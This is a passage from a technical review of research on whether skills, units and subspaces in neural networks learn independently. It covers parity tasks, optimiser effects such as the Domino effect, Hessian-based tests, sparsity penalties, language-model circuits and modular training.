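Width works in a similar way. If every skill needs the same number of parameters, the number of skills a network can learn is proportional to its parameter count $N$, and its final loss is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. Michaud and colleagues derived these exponents informally. Nam and colleagues obtained the same ones from their model, with error bounds and the conditions under which each applies.

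Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, measured the smoothing in a network trained on 64 parity skills of two bits each. The fall in the total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall in the median skill's loss. The network generally learned more frequent skills earlier, with a rank correlation of $-0.80$ between frequency and learning time.

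None of this is evidence that the network learns the skills independently. The calculation uses only the times at which the network learns each skill, and a network whose skills interacted strongly could produce the same times.

### How closely networks follow the model

A real network learns more slowly than the model because it has to find the relevant bits, whereas the model has the skill functions built in. Nam and colleagues corrected for this with a single constant, which slows the model by a factor of 22. They fitted the constant to a network trained on one skill. With the same constant, the model closely predicted when each skill began to emerge in a network with 1,000 hidden units trained on five skills.

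This is better evidence of independence than a smooth curve, because the constant came from a network with only one skill, where interactions between skills could not have affected it. But the network had far more hidden units than it needed. Nam and colleagues estimated from other experiments that about four are enough for one skill, so five skills needed only about 20 of the 1,000.

The fit was worse late in learning, when skills took longer to reach full strength than the model predicted. Several hidden units share each skill, and they finish at different times. Even if the skills are decoupled, the units within a skill still affect each other's learning. Nam and colleagues worked through a network with three hidden units and one skill, in which the gradients for two of the units depend on each other's weights and all three depend on a shared constant in the output.

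Nam and colleagues say that networks lack the strict decoupling of their model. They speculate that the model works anyway because the weights useful for frequent skills change much faster than those useful for rare ones, so the network learns the skills in separate stages, with little interaction between them.

Their own equation limits this explanation. A stage here is the time a skill takes to rise from 5% to 95% of its final strength. With $S=1$ and a starting strength of 0.001, the stages of two skills overlap unless one skill is at least 2.5 times as frequent as the other. For $\alpha=0.6$, the first skill is 3.0 times as frequent as the second, but the second is only 1.9 times as frequent as the third, and the tenth is only 1.2 times as frequent as the eleventh. Smaller starting strengths separate the stages further, but separating the tenth from the eleventh would take a starting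 strength below $10^{-16}$. In a network with hundreds of skills, many must be growing at the same time, so timing alone can't keep their learning separate.

### The Domino effect

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, trained a network with Adam on two independent parity skills with frequencies of 1 and 0.1. The rarer skill began to improve rapidly only after the network had finished learning the common one. It took about twice as long to learn as the common skill, although the difference in frequency would suggest ten times as long. They call this sequence the Domino effect.

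The factor of two is more informative than the order, because independent skills would also be learned in that order. Adam divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient, so making a skill rarer hardly slows its learning when it is trained alone. In the shared network, the rare skill was learned later than when it was trained alone.

An optimiser can cause the delay, as an example with sign descent shows. Sign descent is a simplified relative of Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient and moves every weight by the same amount. Suppose the network has two weights. The common skill's gradient pushes them in the direction $(1,-1)$ with force 0.9, and the rare skill's gradient pushes them in the direction $(1,1)$ with force 0.1. The directions are perpendicular, so under ordinary gradient descent each skill improves as if it were alone. The combined force is $(1.0,-0.8)$.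 Sign descent turns this into $(1,-1)$, so only the common skill improves. Once the common skill's force has dropped below 0.1, the signs become $(1,1)$ and only the rare skill improves.

If each skill had its own weight, the combined force would be $(0.9,0.1)$ and its signs $(1,1)$, so both skills would improve at full speed together. Liu and colleagues found the same contrast in a simple loss with four components. Sign descent reduced all four at once when each depended on its own parameter, but one after another when every parameter affected all of them. The Domino effect under such an optimiser therefore suggests that the skills share weights, because groups of hidden units with no weights in common would not delay each other's learning in this way.

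Liu and colleagues built three models of the effect, each simpler than the last.

The **Geometry model** gives each skill a direction in weight space, as in the example above. When these directions are perpendicular, the predicted learning times depend on the optimiser. Under gradient descent, a skill's learning time is proportional to $1/p$. Under sign descent, the second of two skills takes at most about twice as long as the first, however rare it is. Adam falls between them and doesn't reliably produce the Domino effect in this model, although it did in the real network. If there are more skills than weights, the directions can't all be perpendicular. Learning one skill can then help or hinder learning another, and the model never learns some skills.

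The **Resource model** drops the directions and lets the skills divide a fixed amount of progress. Let $m_i$ be the fraction of skill $i$ still missing. Then

$$\frac{dm_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{p_i\,m_i}{\sum_jp_j\,m_j+N_0},$$

where $N_0$ stands for progress lost to noise and large steps. If $N_0=0$, the missing fractions together shrink at the constant rate $\eta$. With frequencies of 1 and 0.1 and $\eta=1$, the common skill is 99% complete at $t=1.36$ and the rare one at $t=1.99$. Alone, the rare skill would take 0.99, so sharing doubles its time. It is already 37% complete when the common skill reaches 99%, which makes the handover more gradual than in the real network.

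Competition in this model only changes the speed of learning, and at any moment it does so by the same factor for every skill. For any $N_0$, the missing fractions satisfy $m_2=m_1^{p_2/p_1}$, just as they would if they decayed exponentially without competition. Comparing the two skills' learning curves with each other therefore can't reveal the competition. To detect it, one has to compare a skill's curve with the curve for the same skill trained alone.

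The **Domino model** is the limit in which each skill is far more frequent than the next and no progress is lost. The network learns the skills strictly one after another, spending the same time on each, so it learns skill $k$ at a time proportional to $k$ instead of $k^{\alpha+1}$. The total loss then falls as $t^{-\alpha}$. For $\alpha=0.4$, this is $t^{-0.4}$, compared with $t^{-0.29}$ for independent skills under gradient descent.

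Liu and colleagues compared these predictions by training networks with 300 hidden units on 500 parity skills and varying Adam's settings. With the best-performing settings, the exponents tended to lie between the two predictions. This rules out both extremes but doesn't measure interaction between skills, since an optimiser that sped up the learning of each rare skill separately would also steepen the curve.

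### When the hidden layer is too narrow

Skills can also compete for the hidden layer itself. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied this in a linear network where a mixture of regression tasks shares a hidden layer of width $N$. The tasks' relevant input directions, or features, are all perpendicular. A feature's utility is the frequency of its task multiplied by the feature's importance within that task. The best network of width $N$ keeps only the $N$ features with the highest utility, just as the narrow linear networks described earlier keep only the strongest features.

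Suppose one task has a frequency of 0.95 and another 0.05, and the features in each have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. Multiplying frequency by importance gives the common task's first five features utilities of 0.95, 0.24, 0.11, 0.06 and 0.04, while the rare task's first feature has a utility of 0.05. A hidden layer of width 4 therefore represents none of the rare task's features, and a layer of width 5 represents the first one.

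Width also determines whether the network retains what it learns about a rare task. Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound on the gradient from the common tasks, which shrinks with the residual on those tasks. A wide network fits the common tasks almost completely, so their gradient becomes too small to overwrite the rare task's features. In a narrow network, the common tasks always have some residual, and their gradient overwrites any rare feature whose utility is lower than that of the weakest common feature the network holds.

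They tested this by withholding a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then presenting it in a concentrated batch, so that its overall frequency stayed the same. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each batch but forgot it before the next, while wide networks remembered it and learned more from each new batch. Huang and colleagues report less interference between tasks in larger language models as well.

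Earlier sections described how a group that has finished learning stops affecting the others. These results show that this depends on the layer's width, because a narrow layer never finishes learning the common tasks. Since the layer is linear, the tasks compete for its dimensions rather than for individual units.

### A proof for networks that find their own components

Nam and colleagues gave their model its skills in advance. The theorem by Ren and colleagues covers a student network that has to find the components itself. It applies to the setting described earlier, with Gaussian inputs, perpendicular teacher units and an even activation with no low-order terms. All the components contribute to the output on every input, and they differ in strength instead of in how often they appear.

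Take a fourth-order activation, and let $z$ be the squared cosine of the angle between a student unit and a teacher unit of strength $a$. While $z$ is small,

$$\frac{dz}{dt}\approx8a\,z^2,\qquad z(t)\approx\frac{1}{1/z_0-8at}.$$

If $a=1$ and $z_0=0.001$, this expression becomes infinite at $t=125$. At half that time, $z$ is still only 0.002, and at 90% of it, $z$ is 0.01. The student unit's length, which sets the size of its output, stays tiny until its direction is nearly right, so the loss hardly changes for most of this time and then drops suddenly. A component of strength 0.1 takes ten times as long from the same start.

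Ren and colleagues prove that these separate equations give nearly correct times when all the units train together, with both layers learning at once from fresh examples:

- About $P\log P$ student units are enough to learn $P$ components, with high probability.
- One student unit converges to each component, matching its direction and strength. The remaining units stay negligible.
- If the $p$-th component has a strength proportional to $p^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, the loss falls as $t^{-(2\beta-1)/\beta}$ until it reaches a floor proportional to $m^{-(2\beta-1)}$, where $m$ is the number of student units. For $\beta=1$, these are $1/t$ and $1/m$. (Both ignore logarithmic factors.)

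Much of the proof concerns competition between pairings of a unit with a component. Random starting weights almost always give one pairing a lead over its competitors. Growth is so abrupt that even a small lead means this pairing finishes growing while its competitors are still negligible. The learning rate has to be small enough that noise from individual examples doesn't reverse their order.

This task would be harder if the units learned completely independently. Earlier work trained the input weights only on their correlation with the target, which removes all interaction between units. Units then keep aligning with the strong components even after other units have learned them, and the number of units needed to cover the weak components grows exponentially with the inverse of the smallest strength. Squared loss avoids this because fitted components cancel out of the residual, and this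 interaction helps divide the components efficiently among the units.

The theorem guarantees that the network learns all $P$ components only if the number of inputs grows at least as fast as $P^{24}$. Ren and colleagues simulated 1,024 components with 2,048 inputs, far outside that range. The separate equations no longer gave the exact loss, but the relation between loss and computing power had roughly the predicted slope.

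### Skills that build on one another

The skills in all these tasks don't depend on each other. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) removed this restriction by allowing several control bits to be 1 at once. The answer is then the parity of all the task bits for the skills whose control bits are 1.

With four skills of four bits each, the combined skill is a parity of 16 bits. None of 40 networks trained on the combined skill alone learned it within two billion examples. When training also included the four simple skills, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned it, most of them within 200 million examples.

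Minniti and colleagues combined skills in pairs, so that the answer is 0 only if a skill's own parity and a parity shared with other skills are both 1. The loss on one such skill fell in two steps. It first levelled off at half a bit, after the network had learned the skill's own parity, because the answer is certain when that parity is 0 but depends entirely on the shared parity when it is 1. The loss fell again when the network learned the shared parity. In a related task, the order of learning depended on how often each skill appeared in the data. When the combined skill appeared 1.1 times as often as the simpler skill it builds on, networks learned the simpler one first. When it appeared five times as often, they learned most of the combined skills first.

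Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark also tested whether unrelated skills end up in separate hidden units. They trained networks with two hidden layers on two families of skills, each made of three simple skills and their combination. The families shared no control bits or task bits, and no input involved both. The researchers then deleted as many hidden units as they could while still being able to restore the first family's combined skill with brief retraining. In many networks, the same retraining also restored some of the second family's combined skill, so the surviving units had carried parts of both. In others, deleting the units removed the second family's combined skill for good. The outcome depended on the random starting weights. When the researchers trained only on the first family's combined skill and added a penalty that drives all of a unit's weights to zero together, they could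 delete more units and reliably remove the second family's combined skill.

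## Image, multitask and language models

In the parity tasks, control bits marked which skill each input needed, so researchers knew which groups to look for. Image and language data rarely come with such labels, so researchers have to guess what the components are and find the part of the network that serves each one before they can test whether those parts learned independently. Most studies of larger models offer evidence of specialisation or functional separability but do not test for this decoupling.

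### Two tests of interaction

The quicker test compares gradients. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the losses on components A and B with respect to all the network's weights. A small gradient step of size $\eta$ on A alone changes the loss on B by about $-\eta\,g_A\cdot g_B$. Learning A therefore lowers the loss on B if the cosine between the two gradients is positive, raises it if the cosine is negative, and barely changes it if the cosine is near zero. This holds only for plain gradient descent. Under sign descent, one skill can delay another even when their gradients are perpendicular, as in the Domino effect.

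When two gradients are compared by their cosine, both must cover the same weights. The part of the gradient on group A's weights and the part on group B's have no coordinates in common, so their cosine is always zero, even when the groups affect each other's learning. For example, let two groups contribute $u$ and $v$ to one output, with the loss $\tfrac12(1-u-v)^2$. The downhill directions for the two groups are $(r,0)$ and $(0,r)$, where $r=1-u-v$. These are perpendicular, but if $u=0$ and $v$ grows from 0 to 0.5, the gradient on $u$ halves.

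The Hessian's cross-blocks show this dependence because they measure how sensitive one group's gradient is to another group's weights. In the example, the cross-block is 1, the same as each group's own curvature.

The Hessian can also reveal modules that don't consist of whole units. Its eigenvectors are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues measure how sharply the loss curves along them. The cross terms between two eigenvectors of the same Hessian are always zero, so finding such directions doesn't by itself show that modules exist. A more informative test is to compute a separate Hessian for each component and check whether the directions that matter most for A are nearly flat for B.

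### Why a Hessian can look block-diagonal

A Hessian is block-diagonal by unit if all the cross-blocks between different units are zero. In a classifier with many classes, this is approximately true at random starting weights, before any unit has specialised. For cross-entropy, the cross-block between the input weights of units $i$ and $j$ is

$$H_{ij}=E\big[(a_i^{\top}M(x)\,a_j)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,s'(w_j\cdot x)\,x\,x^{\top}\big],\qquad M=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top},$$

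where $p$ holds the predicted probabilities of the $K$ classes.

At the start of training, each of the $K$ classes has a probability of about $1/K$, so $a_i^{\top}Ma_j$ is proportional to the dot product of the two output vectors after subtracting each vector's mean. For random vectors, the cosine between these centred vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{K-1}$ in size. A random ReLU unit is active on half of inputs, and two are active together on about a quarter. On a fixed training set, a cross-block is therefore about $1/(2\sqrt{K-1})$ times the size of a unit's own block, or 17% for 10 classes and 1.6% for 1,000. With a single output and squared loss, it is about 50%.

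A Hessian that looks block-diagonal by unit is weak evidence that the units learn independently, because the small blocks linking different units can add up. Suppose every unit's input weights in a layer of 512 units change by random amounts of the same size. With 10 classes, the changes in the other 511 units together affect a unit's gradient about 3.8 times as much as its own change does, and with 1,000 classes, about 0.36 times as much.

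Training can also change the pattern. Units that specialise to the same component develop similar output vectors and activity, so the blocks between them can grow large even if those between different groups stay small. Once a classifier is nearly certain of its answers, $M$ is close to zero and every block shrinks, including those on the diagonal. A fair test therefore compares the blocks between groups with those within groups.

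### Digits and patterns in one classifier

In 2023, two researchers used Hessians to separate two mechanisms in an image classifier. They made random 6-by-6 black-and-white patterns, gave each a random label from 0 to 9, and enlarged them to the size of MNIST's handwritten digits. Each training image was the average of a digit and a pattern with the same label, so the network could classify it from either one.

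A convolutional network trained on these images learned to use both the digits and the patterns. It reached about 95% accuracy on the averaged images and more than 50% on digits alone and on patterns alone. The main experiments used a version with extra pretraining that had high accuracy on each alone. That pretraining may have made the mechanisms easier to separate, although quick checks on the original network gave qualitatively similar results.

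To damage one mechanism and spare the other, they changed the network's weights by

$$\Delta\theta=t\,(I-V^{\top}V)\,v,$$

where $v$ is a top Hessian eigenvector for the mechanism to damage and the rows of $V$ are the top eigenvectors for the mechanism to keep. Multiplying by $I-V^{\top}V$ removes the part of $v$ that would affect the second mechanism most, and $t$ sets the distance. Moving in such a direction raised the loss on one kind of pure image and largely preserved performance on the other. The researchers could do this for either mechanism.

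The two mechanisms are therefore functionally separable, but they separate into directions in weight space rather than sets of units. The researchers had expected the relevant features to be spread over many units.

The result also implies a limited form of decoupling at the end of training. The change avoids the top eigenvectors for the protected mechanism, so it hardly affects the gradient of that mechanism's loss on its own pure images. But each training image contained both a digit and a pattern. The two mechanisms shared a residual on these images, and the experiment didn't measure how they interacted through it.

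The same researchers also looked for modules in a network trained on modular addition, without using a separate dataset for each module. The modules were frequencies, visible as circles in the first layer. The researchers moved the weights steadily further from the trained solution along selected Hessian directions. The circles were still recognisable at a distance of 10, but by 15 one had broken. One frequency can therefore fail while the others keep their structure. This supports the view that the frequencies are functionally separable, but it does not show how they affected each other during training.

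This search was hard to get working, and the researchers considered it the part of their method least likely to carry over to large models. Computing time is another obstacle, because the time needed to find a Hessian's eigenvalues grows roughly with the square of the number of weights, while training time grows roughly in proportion to that number.

### Colour and digit units

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, looked for separate units. They trained a network on Colored-MNIST, in which each digit is red or green, to distinguish the digits 0 to 4 from the digits 5 to 9. In the training data, 90% of the first class were red and 90% of the second were green, so the network could use colour as a shortcut. It learned colour early, and the digit became dominant later.

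After training, Li and colleagues froze everything except the final layer and retrained that layer twice, once to predict the digit class and once to predict the colour. Both times they added an L1 penalty, which penalises the absolute size of each weight and so drives unneeded weights to zero. Only four of the 32 units in the last hidden layer remained in use, three for the digit class and one for colour. They conclude that different units model different features when a task has few relevant features.

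An L1 penalty would select few units even if many carried the same information. Suppose one unit's activity is $c$ and another's is $0.9c$, where $c$ encodes colour. Reading $c$ takes a weight of 1 from the first unit and 1.11 from the second. The penalty is lowest when only the first unit is used, although colour could still be read from the second if the first were deleted. The experiment therefore shows that the two features can be read from separate units, which is some evidence of specialisation. It doesn't show that the other 28 units carry neither feature, or that deleting the colour unit would leave digit recognition intact.

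The theory in the same paper assumes that the network contains two "decoupled" subnetworks, one for the digit and one for colour. In that assumption, decoupling means that the subnetworks use different units and that the connections between them have a negligible effect in the long run. Their gradients still depend on each other. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ measure how much training the digit and colour subnetworks have received. The residual on an example that mainly trains the digit subnetwork is

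$$1+\gamma w_2-w_1,$$

where $\gamma$ is the relative strength of the example's effect on the colour subnetwork. With $\gamma=0.5$, $w_1=0.1$ and $w_2=0.4$, the residual is 1.1. Without any training of the colour subnetwork, it would be 0.9. The two subnetworks are therefore still coupled.

### Units and subspaces in multitask networks

Information that is mixed across units can still occupy separate subspaces, or sets of directions in the layer's activity. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* tested this in recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks. The main comparison was between two tasks with no computation in common: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two overlapping stimuli was stronger.

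The researchers trained some networks with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and others with tanh units. They first measured how much each unit's activity varied in each task. In the softplus network, 74% of units specialised in one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh network.

They then divided the hidden layer into one part per task, either by sorting whole units directly or by first applying a rotation or a more general invertible linear map. To test each division, they set one part's activity to zero at every time step and measured accuracy on both tasks. A division scores high if removing each part lowers accuracy on that part's task but not on the other.

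| Activation | Whole units | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh network's score of zero might have come from a poor assignment of units, but a search for a better one raised the score only to 0.08. A rotation worked much better, which is evidence that the network's functions can be separated by subspace, though they can hardly be separated by unit.

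The search for separable parts rewarded parts that contained enough information for their task. The scores measure the effects of deleting the parts it found, which the researchers tested afterwards on held-out data. This is why the softplus score can be lower for a linear map than for a rotation, even though every rotation is a linear map.

The difference between the tanh and softplus networks is consistent with the results for linear networks, where nothing tied a mode to a particular unit. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, whereas a softplus unit, like a ReLU, outputs almost zero for strongly negative ones. This may be why functions were more closely tied to units in the softplus network, though the comparison doesn't isolate this cause.

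The study looked for separate subspaces for content and artistic style in pretrained vision models, and for meaning and grammar in language models. It evaluated the subspaces by retrieval. In the vision test, every image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style, and the researchers checked which ones were nearest in each subspace. This shows what information a subspace carries, but it is weaker evidence of functional separability than deleting the subspace and measuring performance.

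None of these tests shows that the subspaces learned independently. If each unit contributes to both tasks, its weights receive gradients from both, so an update for one task can disturb the other.

### Sparsity penalties

Tasks are more likely to use separate connections if training discourages unnecessary ones. In *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026) trained networks with three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units to calculate $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ from the same pair of binary numbers, with a separate block of outputs for each task. They added an L1 penalty of varying strength and ran each condition 30 times.

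They then silenced one weight at a time and measured how much the output for each rule changed. For each rule and each weight matrix, they kept the weights with the largest effect, at most a quarter of the matrix, and set the rest to zero. The resulting subnetworks are sets of individual weights, so one hidden unit can belong to several of them.

Without a penalty, these subnetworks only partly preserved performance on their own rule. At a penalty strength of 1, they preserved it much better with about the same number of weights. At a strength of 5, they needed far fewer weights and performed nearly as well as the full network. Performance on the other rules fell by varying amounts, as expected for rules that share some arithmetic.

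Shi and colleagues also scored how far each weight's importance was concentrated on a single rule. After 5,000 passes through the data, the median score in the deepest of the three hidden-layer weight matrices was 0.277 without a penalty, and 0.481, 0.883 and 0.874 at penalty strengths of 1, 5 and 10. At a strength of 5, the median was 0.516 after 1,000 passes, so much of the separation developed later in training. The first matrix remained comparatively unspecialised, which suggests that early layers are still shared between rules.

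As a control, an L2 penalty, which penalises squared weights, produced larger subnetworks than an L1 penalty of the same nominal strength. These subnetworks preserved their rules less well and had lower scores in the deeper layers. The simplest explanation is that the two penalties act differently near zero. An L1 penalty of strength $l$ pulls every nonzero weight toward zero with a constant force $l$, so a weight at zero stays there unless the loss pulls on it with a force greater than $l$. The pull of an L2 penalty fades as the weight shrinks, so it can't hold a weight at zero.

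An L1 penalty might therefore help to decouple groups as well as specialise them, by stopping units with correlated activities from forming connections to each other's outputs. Shi and colleagues didn't test this, but they found that stronger penalties didn't make activity uniformly less correlated, and in deeper layers more pairs of units had intermediate correlations.

The evidence for functional separability was broader. The subnetworks remained selective with logical rules, with arithmetic on images of digits and in a small transformer. The researchers could also connect the subnetworks for simpler rules to carry out a composite calculation without retraining.

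### Shared units in language models

Large language models show signs of functional separability even without an imposed partition. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) summarises an experiment by Han and colleagues on six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They identified the 0.1% of units that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. The average overlap between tasks' units was 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. When they replaced the activity of one task's units with activity from an altered version of the input, accuracy dropped by 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5% on tasks in different domains.

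Those models had already finished training. In a preprint, Li and Li trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and examined it at every step to see how such groups form. They followed 14 tasks, each made of pairs of sentences that differ at one position and need different continuations. For each task, they estimated every unit's effect by multiplying the difference in its activity between the two sentences by the gradient of the output with respect to that activity. They then listed the 1% of units with the largest estimates for that task.

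Li and Li describe the partition as "pre-carved". Before training began, two similar grammar tasks shared 15.3% of their lists, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Both tasks required a determiner to agree with a noun, as in "this book" and "these books", but one used regular nouns and the other irregular ones. A third version, with an adjective between the two words, shared only about 3% with either.

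That description may suggest more organisation than the measurement supports. Similar sentences produce similar activity and gradients even in a network with random weights, so the same units can rank highly for both. Li and Li attribute the overlap to an alignment between the inputs, the random weights and the output, and say that no circuits exist at that point. The initial overlap shows how similarly an untrained network responds to the tasks and is not evidence of learned specialisation.

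The overlap between the two similar tasks then rose in two sudden jumps:

| | First jump | Second jump |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | +0.080 at steps 23–25 | +0.142 at steps 74–75 |
| Run 2 | +0.067 at steps 18–19 | +0.154 at steps 79–80 |

After the second jump in run 2, the tasks shared 53% to 61% of their lists. The jumps are better evidence of a developing shared group, because they occurred in both runs and only in the language tasks, where the loss was falling. The physical-reasoning tasks, which the model had barely begun to learn, showed no lasting change.

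Li and Li call these jumps "lock-in", a term that is harder to justify because neither the overlap nor the shared group's membership stayed stable. In run 1, the overlap later fell to 0.19 and recovered to 0.30. In run 2, it dropped by 0.151 around step 115 and then rose by 0.149. Li and Li have no explanation for these two changes, which were as large as the second jump. Also in run 2, 165 units belonged to the shared group at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered or left it at least three times.

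Li and Li also found that the shared group received 2.25 times as much total gradient as the units for the adjective task at first, and 2.73 times as much later. This imbalance was well outside the range for random groups of the same size. Yet the two groups' weights changed by similar amounts and stayed about equal in overall size. Li and Li call this "relative deprivation" that doesn't propagate.

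The optimiser could explain the missing effect. Training used AdamW, so a unit whose gradients are consistently 2.73 times as large as another's still moves at about the same speed. The weights had also changed very little, with their sizes drifting by less than 1%, so a large difference was unlikely to have appeared yet. Equal updates despite the gradient imbalance therefore show neither that the imbalance was harmless nor that the groups were competing.

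Random groups are also an incomplete control, because gradient sizes can vary between layers. Around 40% of the units for the two similar tasks were in the first layer, but none of the units for the adjective task were. Random groups with the same distribution over layers as the task groups would separate the effects of task and depth.

Li and Li compared the directions of the task gradients within the shared group. Around the second jump in run 2, the cosine between these gradients rose from 0.32 to 0.62, so under plain gradient descent, learning one task would have helped the other. In run 1, the cosine collapsed temporarily, then recovered. Li and Li didn't test functional separability or decoupling, because they didn't delete the groups or change one group's weights and remeasure the gradient on another. They caution that their results come from two runs of one model and mainly concern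 one grammatical construction.

### A theorem about independent gradients

Rohweder, Dutta and Gurevych's *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026), also a preprint, gives a theoretical reason why specialised parts of language models would learn nearly independently. In their account, separate passages of a text give independent evidence about a shared hidden variable, such as its topic, and the model infers that variable by adding up the evidence from each passage.

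Let $u_i$ be the gradient of the model's estimate of the evidence from passage $i$. The total gradient is $u=\sum_i u_i$, and the Fisher matrix is $F=E[uu^{\top}]$. This matrix measures how sensitive the model's predictions are to its weights, and it equals the average Hessian of the cross-entropy loss when the model's probabilities are correct. Expanding it gives

$$F=\sum_i E[u_iu_i^{\top}]+R,\qquad R=\sum_{i\neq j}E[u_iu_j^{\top}].$$

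The theorem states that $R$ is of order $\varepsilon$ if the cosine between any two of these gradients is at most $\varepsilon$ in size. It assumes this low interference rather than deriving it from the structure of text. Rohweder and colleagues infer that the Fisher matrix is approximately block-diagonal and that training therefore favours specialised circuits.

The conclusion doesn't follow even from that assumption. Take a network with two weights, and let $u_1=(s,0)$ and $u_2=(0,s)$, where $s$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. The two gradients are perpendicular on every example, so $\varepsilon=0$ and the theorem implies $R=0$. But $u=(s,s)$, which gives

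$$F=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cross terms are as large as the diagonal terms. The proof bounds the average dot product $E[u_i\cdot u_j]$, which can be zero even when the matrix $E[u_iu_j^{\top}]$ is not. A valid proof would have to assume that the whole matrix is small, for example because the gradients from different passages are uncorrelated across examples.

Rohweder and colleagues tested the assumption in small transformers with six layers of eight attention heads. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each head's output and reported the smallest cosine between any two heads' gradients, but the assumption requires the largest cosine to be small. With 48 heads there are 1,128 pairs, so the smallest cosine would be only about 0.001 even if the cosines were spread evenly between 0 and 1 in absolute value.

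The largest cosine by this measure must be 1, because the model adds together the outputs of all the heads in a layer and the loss therefore has the same gradient with respect to each head's output. The theorem is also about weights rather than the outputs measured here, so a relevant test would compute the gradient of each passage's evidence with respect to the weights and report the largest overlaps.

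Their training experiment does support a different claim. It compared ten pairs of transformers trained on data with or without the shared hidden variable. Only the transformers trained on data with the variable developed strong "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. They also showed a stronger Hydra effect, in which later parts of a model compensate when a researcher removes an earlier one. But the smallest gradient cosine was similarly low in both kinds of transformer, so it can't explain the difference.

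The Hydra effect complicates tests of functional separability in language models. If other parts of the model compensate for a deleted group, performance on that group's component may drop only a little, even though the group normally computes it. A small drop is therefore weak evidence that the group is unspecialised.

Li and Li's experiment doesn't test the theorem, which depends on the directions of gradients from independent pieces of evidence. The gradient imbalance in the experiment is a difference in size, and its measure of direction compares two nearly identical grammar tasks, whose gradients one would expect to overlap.

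### Partitions that researchers impose

Researchers can also build the partition into training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, first checked whether ordinary training makes this unnecessary. They divided the inputs and outputs of a layer into matching clusters and calculated

$$C=\frac{\text{sum of squared weights within clusters}}{\text{sum of all squared weights}}.$$

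A score of 1 means that no connections run between clusters. With $k$ clusters, random weights score about $1/k$.

Clustering ordinary trained weights failed to produce separate modules. In a network trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs, the best two clusters scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Grouping weights by the similarity of their gradients during training helped somewhat, but the score stayed close to chance. Results were similar for a language model with 70 million parameters.

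Other kinds of group could still exist in those networks. Any method that sorts whole units can miss separate subspaces if they are rotated relative to the units. Even groups of whole units can score at chance if they share inputs and outputs. In modular addition, every unit receives input from all the numbers and contributes to all the answers, so dividing the numbers into two clusters would give a score of about 0.5 even though the units form clean groups by frequency.

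Golechha and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards a high $C$. They divided each layer into equal clusters before training but didn't assign tasks to the clusters. On CIFAR-10, the four clusters came to specialise in different classes. One cluster could recognise trucks with the other three switched off, and accuracy on trucks fell when only that cluster was switched off. The same was true of another cluster for deer. This is evidence of functional separability, at least for some classes.

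They also fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, in the same way. One or two of the four clusters were usually enough to predict the next token correctly, whereas a model fine-tuned without the penalty needed three or four for a large share of examples. A small transformer solved modular addition with every layer completely divided into clusters. Clusters stay coupled even after the connections between them are removed, because they still contribute to the same output and share its residual.

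Gradient routing, which Golechha and colleagues cite as a related method, also assigns the tasks. It blocks the gradients from chosen training data so that they update only a chosen part of the network. For a network with one hidden layer, this changes the equation for a unit's input weights to

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=a_i\,E[m_i(x)\,r(x)\,s'(w_i\cdot x)\,x],$$

where $m_i(x)$ is 1 if unit $i$ may learn from input $x$ and 0 otherwise. The mask determines which weights each example can change, but the residual $r(x)$ still contains the output of every active unit.

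Routing therefore enforces a division of labour but doesn't guarantee that the groups are functionally separable or decoupled. Suppose group B outputs 0.3 on an input from task A, whose target is 1. Group A then learns to produce the remaining 0.7. The mask prevents group B from learning to output 0 on that input, and deleting group B later would reduce the total output from 1 to 0.7. Switching group B off on task A's data during training would avoid this problem, because group A would have to learn the whole task.

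Sparse competition can create the division between groups automatically. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router selects a few experts, which are groups of units, for each input. If only one expert contributes, the others have no effect on the residual for that input, as in a gated network with only one open pathway. Some of these methods, such as MONET, learn the division without human-specified tasks.

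The experts still interact through the router's selection. Suppose the router scores two experts 0.51 and 0.49 on an input and selects the higher one. A small update from another input could reverse the order, and the first expert would then receive no gradient from the original input. Experts that never process the same input learn independently only while the assignment of inputs stays fixed, and during training that assignment depends on what all the experts have learned.
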